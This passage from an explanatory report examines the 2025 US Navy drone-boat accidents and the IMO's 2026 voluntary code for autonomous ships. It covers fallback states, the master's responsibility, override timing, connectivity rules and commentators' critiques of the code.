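An operator elsewhere would have had to see the boat move, realise that it should not, and stop the engine within that time. A switch on the boat that physically blocks the engine from starting would work better, because a mistaken radio command could not override it. Someone would have to go aboard to release the switch after the tow, and the boat could not use its engine if the towline broke, but these seem minor drawbacks in a harbour with a crew alongside. A weaker alternative is to require two separate commands to start the engine, as spacecraft do for hazardous actions.

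In July, during a test off the California coast, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, describes videos in which the moving boat hits the other's starboard side, vaults over its deck and lands back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) adds that the moving boat approached at high speed and hit a wave before it rode up onto the other. BlackSea built one of the boats and its competitor Saronic built the other, but Reuters did not say whose boat stalled.

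Officials were trying to fix a software fault on the stalled boat when the collision happened. The more urgent command was for the healthy boat to stop or turn. If it was travelling at 20 knots, it covered the last 200 m in about 19 seconds. An operator concentrating on the stalled boat could easily have taken that long to look at the other one.

One unnamed person with direct knowledge of the June and July accidents told Reuters that both resulted from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. If the account is right, a faster radio connection to the operators would not have fixed the communication breakdowns, because they occurred between two programs. The account also implies that three sources could command a boat: its builder's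 control software, another company's autonomy software and the operators. The builder's software must put an operator's "stop" ahead of anything the autonomy software sends, and respond safely if the autonomy software sends nothing.

The boats also needed a way to avoid each other that did not depend on those connections. A stalled boat could broadcast a warning that made every nearby boat keep clear, but only if its radio and software still worked. A moving boat's own sensors would be the better safeguard, because they could detect an obstacle whether or not it was transmitting.

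### What changed afterwards

After the June accident, the Navy held a safety stand-down with everyone involved in the activity and said it was adding safety procedures, but did not describe them. The collision happened within weeks, during a separate test.

Reuters reported in August 2025, citing two unnamed people, that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had since indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, one of the companies whose software controlled some of the boats. The Pentagon did not answer questions about the pause or the causes of the accidents. L3Harris declined to discuss the contract and said it stood behind the safety of its product. The timing suggests the pause is connected to the collision, but nobody has confirmed on the record that L3Harris software contributed to it.

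The Navy opened an office for robotic and autonomous systems in December 2025 to bring together 47 programmes, according to Military Times' *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* (2026). The office may make it easier to settle which company's software has priority on a boat, though the article doesn't present it as a response to the accidents. The article describes the findings of a congressional watchdog, which completed its classified report in March 2025, before any of the three tests.

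Both companies' boats were doing more demanding work by the summer of 2026. Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) reports that US forces used three of Saronic's Corsair boats to strike a naval base in Iran, and that BlackSea's boat, the GARC, took part in the sinking of a retired warship off Hawaii on 17 July. A GARC can travel at 22 knots. Operators can drive it manually or give it a target to follow by radar, and they can control the boats one at a time or as a swarm. An operator who needs to override one boat in a swarm must first identify it.

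## The IMO code for autonomous ships

The boats in the Lake Erie and California accidents were small craft on US government work, and the first international code for autonomous ships would not have covered them. The Maritime Safety Committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the code in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111). It invited governments to put the code into effect on 1 July and to apply it, as far as practicable, to ships under 500 gross tonnage as well. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) applies to cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, and to the remote operations centres (ROCs) that control them (paragraph 2.1). It excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships and government ships on non-commercial service.

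A MASS may have a full crew, because the code can apply to a single function such as automatic collision avoidance (2.3). According to the preamble, an automated ship is a MASS only if the technology replaces or augments work that people on board would otherwise do. The flag state (the country where the ship is registered) must also decide that the existing rules are impracticable or insufficient.

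The code is not mandatory, and its rules are worded with "should". A flag state that adopts it approves each ship's design and plan of operation. The flag state, or an organisation it recognises, then issues a certificate for the ship (5.1) and one for each ROC that operates it (5.3). The principles in Part II apply to every ship under the code. Part III sets goals for functions such as navigation and connectivity. The flag state may waive some Part III chapters, depending on what the ship does.

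### Envelope, domain and fallback state

Chapter 8 limits what a ship may do at two levels. The operational envelope is "the description of the MASS's operational capabilities and limitations" (4.27). It covers the whole ship, including where it may sail, in what weather, traffic and radio coverage, and how people and software divide the work (8.3.1.2). The operational design domain is "the design range in which a system can operate as intended" (4.26). It applies to a single system, such as a camera, and each system should be able to detect whether it is still inside its domain (8.3.2.2).

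A fallback state is "a predefined state entered when it is not possible for the MASS to stay" within its envelope (4.12). A ship in thickening fog could pass through these conditions:

| Condition | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | The ship is within its envelope (4.24) | Cameras and radar both work |
| Degraded state | A system has left its domain, but the ship is still within its envelope (8.3.3) | Fog blinds the cameras, and the ship slows down and continues on radar |
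| Fallback state | The ship cannot stay within its envelope (8.4.1) | The radar fails too, and the ship anchors |
| Contingency plan | The ship has deviated beyond its fallback state (8.5) | The anchor drags, and the company calls a tug |

The same fault can therefore affect two ships differently. If the first ship's approved envelope had not allowed it to sail on radar alone, the fog would have put it straight into a fallback state. A ship that is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state is in an "unsafe state" (4.41), and the system should raise an alert (13.4.1.2).

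The conditions for entering a fallback state, the actions to take and the recovery procedure should be defined in advance and testable (8.4.2). The ship should avoid harming people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment until it is back within its envelope (8.4.3). Depending on the risk assessment, it may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time (8.4.4). For example, a ship whose only fallback is to anchor would have none if the water became too deep.

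The code does not specify whether a ship may leave its fallback state by itself or has to wait for its operators, as most spacecraft in safe mode do, so the recovery procedure must specify this.

The code's use of "fallback state" is not fully consistent. Paragraph 9.6.2 uses the term for a system that continues at reduced performance after a failure. Under chapter 8, this would be a degraded state as long as the ship remained within its envelope. The form for the ship's official record follows chapter 8 and lists fallback states for the ship as a whole. Designers would be wise to follow chapter 8 too, because an operator who hears "fallback" needs to know whether the ship is still on its voyage.

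### One master, aboard or ashore

A human master should be responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and have the means to intervene when necessary (8.7.3). The master is responsible for safe operation "at all times" (14.2.1.10) and may be on board or in an ROC (14.2.1.11), but should be on board if any crew or other people are (14.2.1.12).

Read literally, that last rule conflicts with rescues by uncrewed ships. Chapter 21 expects an uncrewed ship to be able to help people in distress and to give them a way to talk to an ROC once they are aboard (21.2.4). The ship then has persons on board while its master is ashore. The rule is probably meant for people who are due to sail with the ship, but the paragraph makes no exception for people who are rescued.

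Several masters may take responsibility during a voyage, but only one at a time (14.2.1.13–14). When command passes to, within or between ROCs, the incoming master should have enough time, resources and procedures to understand the situation and become familiar with the ship and the centre (14.2.1.15). Operators should not be able to control the ship from two places at once, both the ship and the ROC should show which place has control, and control should not be lost during a transfer (18.2.5).

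The code does not require command and control to move at the same moment. Often they don't need to, since the master of a conventional ship is responsible while another officer steers. But if the master is in one centre and the controls are in another, the master's orders depend on the link between the centres as well as the link to the ship, and the handover procedure has to allow for both links.

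Below the master, the crew and remote operators responsible for the ship should be able to understand the system's reports, supervise the system, check its decisions where appropriate, and intervene or override it if required (8.7.1). They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take responsibility (8.7.4). Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those that the international convention on seafarers' training requires, plus training in remote operation (14.4.2).

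An autonomous navigation system needs the master's approval for only some decisions. It should not be able to use or change a voyage plan it receives until the master has approved the plan and verified that it is correct (16.4.1.1). The system does not need approval to turn to avoid a collision. It should act in time and follow the international collision regulations (16.4.3), and people can override it. This division is sensible because the master can study a plan in port, whereas waiting for approval of an avoiding turn could leave too little time to make it.

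### Taking over in time

Operators should be able to take control "in a time frame that minimizes risk and disruption to ongoing operations" (10.7.3). The code doesn't set this time or "ample time" in seconds, and no single number would suit every ship. In the earlier example, the small cargo ship's operator had 65 seconds to start braking, and the operator of a larger ship would need an earlier warning. The company has to work out the figure for its own ship, and the flag state has to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

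The code defines an override as taking over functions or systems that are under autonomous or remote operation (4.28). People on board could therefore override an ROC as well as the ship's software. An override for a navigation system should be simple to operate, independent of the system it controls, and able to give control immediately (16.5). If the navigation software freezes, for example, the command to take over must be able to bypass it. Spirit's operators needed the same independence when they sent the "crippled mode" command.

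Even an override that is independent of the navigation system needs a working link to shore. Connectivity should remain at capacity after any single failure (17.2.5), so in practice the data needs at least two routes. Two antennas on one power supply would not be enough, because the supply could fail. The company should add further redundancy according to its risk assessment (17.2.6).

The company has to consider latency, the delay that a network adds to a message, along with bandwidth, data integrity, reliability and resilience (17.2.3). The code sets no maximum latency. With a delay of two seconds in each direction, a ship at 12 knots would travel about 25 m during a message's round trip, which is tolerable in open water but could be too much beside a quay. The code therefore calls for separate connectivity requirements for each phase of the voyage and mode of operation (17.2.8).

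The override and connectivity rules are in Part III, so a flag state may agree to waive the chapters that contain them if the ship's functions make them irrelevant. The rules on the master's means to intervene (8.7.3) and the operators' ability to take over in time (10.7.3) are in Part II, which has no waiver provision.

### A link lost in the middle of a crossing

In a hypothetical example, a cargo ship with nobody aboard is crossing a busy strait at 12 knots. Satellite and mobile network links connect it to an ROC, where its master and a remote operator work. The flag state has approved an envelope that lets the ship sail for five minutes with both links down. After that it enters a fallback state, slows to 6 knots and heads for a waiting area outside the main traffic. These figures are invented because the code sets none.

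| Event | What the code asks for | What it leaves to the flag state |
|---|---|---|
| The ship prepares to leave | The master approves the voyage plan (16.4.1.1), and the company defines the fallback states (8.4.2) | Whether those fallback states are safe enough |
| The satellite link fails | The other link maintains capacity (17.2.5), and operators receive an alert about the lost backup (13.4.1.3) | Whether the ship may continue the crossing on one link |
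| The mobile link slows down | The most important data goes first (17.2.7), and someone or something checks performance against the stated requirements (17.2.9) | The lowest bandwidth and longest delay to accept |
| The mobile link fails | The ship enters a fallback state "when necessary" (17.2.9), and its machinery tolerates the loss (24.2.5) | How long the ship may continue first |
| The ship enters its fallback state | It notifies the remote operators (8.4.5) and avoids harming others (8.4.3) | Which response suits which waters |
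| A link returns | The ship and ROC check that data is intact and comes from an authorised source (17.2.10) | Who may end the fallback state |

The notification in the fifth row would not arrive because both links are down. Operators should always know the state of their connection (18.2.4), so they would have to treat the loss of contact as the notification and assume that the ship was following its approved response. They could warn other ships or the local traffic service by other means, but the notification rule covers only the ship's own crew and remote operators.

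Most of the decisions in the right-hand column are hard to make well without considering other traffic. Suppose that when the mobile link fails, a second ship is 4 nautical miles away to port on a crossing course. The distance is closing at 20 knots, so the ships would meet in 12 minutes. Under the collision regulations, the second ship must give way, and the uncrewed ship must at first keep its course and speed so that the other crew can plan around it.

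Five minutes later the ships are 2.3 miles apart, and the uncrewed ship enters its fallback state. At 6 knots it covers 0.7 miles in the remaining seven minutes instead of the 1.4 miles the other crew expected. If that crew had planned to pass half a mile behind it, they would now cross close in front of it. The fallback response would have created a danger that did not exist while the ship was continuing without a link.

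A ship under the code has to follow the collision regulations (16.2), with no exception for fallback states. The fallback response should therefore complete any encounter under way before slowing the ship down. The ship also has to watch whether the other crew give way, and act by itself if they don't. Chapter 8 doesn't state any of this explicitly, so the company has to build these steps into the response and the flag state has to notice if they are missing.

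The flag state could also refuse to allow the five minutes. Remote operators "should always be able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions (8.7.2), which, read strictly, means that no envelope could include any period without a link. But then a brief dropout would trigger a fallback response, perhaps in the middle of the strait. Allowing a short period without a link seems the better reading, provided that the ship can deal with traffic unaided for that long. Paragraph 17.2.9 supports this reading because it requires a fallback state only "when necessary".

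The rule is stricter if communication fails after a security incident. The ship should enter an appropriate fallback state and be able to stay in it until secure communication and control return (12.6). If intruders have compromised the ROC, there should be a separate way to shut off its communications and control, so someone may have to cut a link that still works (12.4.3). Another secure centre can take over if one is available.

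The code calls in general terms for operators to be able to send and receive timely commands (18.2.4), but it does not require the ship to discard old commands when a lost link is restored. The company would need to add that rule itself.

Afterwards, investigators should be able to reconstruct what the ship, its software and its remote operators did (9.10.4). The ship and ROC should keep the data for at least 30 days (9.10.2). That is long enough for an accident reported promptly, but it may be too short for a faulty setting that lies unused for months, as the one on Mars Global Surveyor did for five. Major software changes call for an additional survey (5.2.2.4), so the survey papers might still record the change after the data is gone. The code does not itself require a ship to keep an earlier software version to return to.

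### Responsible at all times, able to act some of the time

During those minutes without a link, the master ashore is still responsible for the ship but cannot command it. In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, da Luz calls this kind of problem a "capability gap", meaning that someone holds operational responsibility without the information, time, authority or means to discharge it. The criticism is about practical command. Da Luz notes that the code does not settle who is liable for damage or guilty of an offence.

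The text partly meets the criticism by calling for ample time, sufficient information, a usable override and an adequate link, which are close to da Luz's conditions. But it states them as aims, and the company and flag state must set the specific values. The master's responsibility, however, is unconditional, so the master is no less responsible if the flag state accepts a poor link.

The master also has no stated part in choosing the fallback states. The company proposes them and the flag state approves them, perhaps long before a particular master takes command. A master can still refuse to approve the voyage plan, and the company's safety management system should preserve the master's overriding authority (11.2.3.5). A master who thinks the fallback response is unsafe for the strait can therefore stop the voyage, but this power is strongest before departure.

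The code sets no limit on how many ships one master or remote operator may handle. An ROC with several ships needs a separate manning document for each, and every flag state concerned must approve its plan for dividing the work (5.9.4). Adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a review of the assumptions behind the approval (6.4.2). These checks are useful, but they would not prevent a flag state from accepting the kind of overlap that raised concern in the analysis of the three-ship fleet.

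For da Luz, the gap can also become a problem under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Article 94 requires flag states to exercise effective control over their ships and to ensure that each has a qualified master. Under Article 98, they must also require masters to assist people in danger at sea. If someone fell overboard from a yacht near the imagined ship while its links were down, the master could not order it to help. The master would probably not be at fault, because the duty extends only to what may reasonably be expected. Under the code, ships should have rescue equipment that people can use without a crew (21.2.3), but it does not specify whether a ship in a fallback state should look for anyone who needs that equipment.

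### Can a supervised function be autonomous?

In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, a commentary from the Centre for International Law in Singapore, Friedman (2026) raises an almost opposite objection, that the duties of human oversight seem to contradict the definition of an autonomous ship. Friedman therefore questions whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice. The commentary was written before the final text was public and cites a draft, so some paragraph numbers and wording differ from the adopted code.

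In the adopted text, "autonomous" describes processes or equipment designed and verified to determine control actions "without human intervention" under specified conditions (4.2). A function can meet that definition even if a person could intervene, which partly resolves the contradiction. For example, a collision avoidance system that chooses and makes a turn by itself is autonomous during that turn, even if someone in an ROC could have stopped it.

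Friedman makes a stronger case about paragraph 8.7.2, which assumes that operating a ship without any human interaction "has limitations". If people must always be ready to take over, the software can make the decisions, but the company still has to pay for a watch and a communications link. The code therefore permits autonomous functions but leaves little room for a ship that nobody supervises. This limits the business case for autonomous ships more than it shows a flaw in the definition.

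The adopted text also does not require anybody to be on board, although the commentary treats the minimum manning rules as a sign that it does. The manning document specifies whether crew or remote operators fill each post (14.2.1.5), and the master may be ashore if nobody is on board. Friedman also asks whether an ROC could run without people. A centre staffed only by software would not comply, because the adopted text defines a remote operator as "a qualified person" (4.32) and says an ROC should have enough qualified personnel (18.2.2).

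Keeping people in charge may have a legal advantage. The law of the sea defines pollution as something that humans introduce into the marine environment. Friedman asks whether a spill caused by technology without human intervention would count as pollution, and suggests that preserving the human element, even if that means less autonomy, might help solve the problem.

### What the governments have answered, and when the code may bind

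The committee adopted the code before either commentary addressed the final text, and it has not replied to them directly, but its members had raised several of the same concerns. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records the view that the human element must remain central, with clear roles and effective oversight in every mode of operation. One state stressed that the code had to be consistent with the law of the sea on the duties of masters and flag states. It also wanted liability addressed, possibly including strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for the more autonomous ships. The adopted preamble requires conformity with the law of the sea but does not mention liability.

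The committee agreed that separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks were unnecessary "at this stage". One delegation doubted that there was enough experience to treat an ROC as part of a ship's bridge under watchkeeping rules. The final text lets each flag state decide (14.1.3). Another view was that the code did not deal sufficiently with connectivity, and that the networks needed a capacity analysis and an oversight mechanism like the one for the maritime distress system.

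The committee's main response is an experience-building phase, in which governments and companies will report on how the voluntary code works before anyone makes it mandatory. Da Luz proposes testing transfers between ROCs, poor connections, competing alerts from several ships and attempted overrides under time pressure. Near misses and failed interventions would be more informative than a count of voyages without accidents, because a ship can complete hundreds of uneventful crossings without anyone discovering whether its override works in time. However, companies would have to report episodes that may embarrass them.

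The phase does not yet have a framework. The working group ran out of time to discuss one in May, and the committee put it on the agenda for its next session. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) gives the dates as 14 to 18 December 2026, so the session had not begun as of 4 December. The working group's draft instructions include designing the framework, a reporting template and specifications for a data repository, and preparing requests for the specialist sub-committees that will review the code.

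Work on the mandatory version should start in 2028, together with a new SOLAS chapter to give it legal force, according to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*. The IMO plans to adopt the mandatory code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group accepted that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption, though it recognised that it might have to revisit the date.
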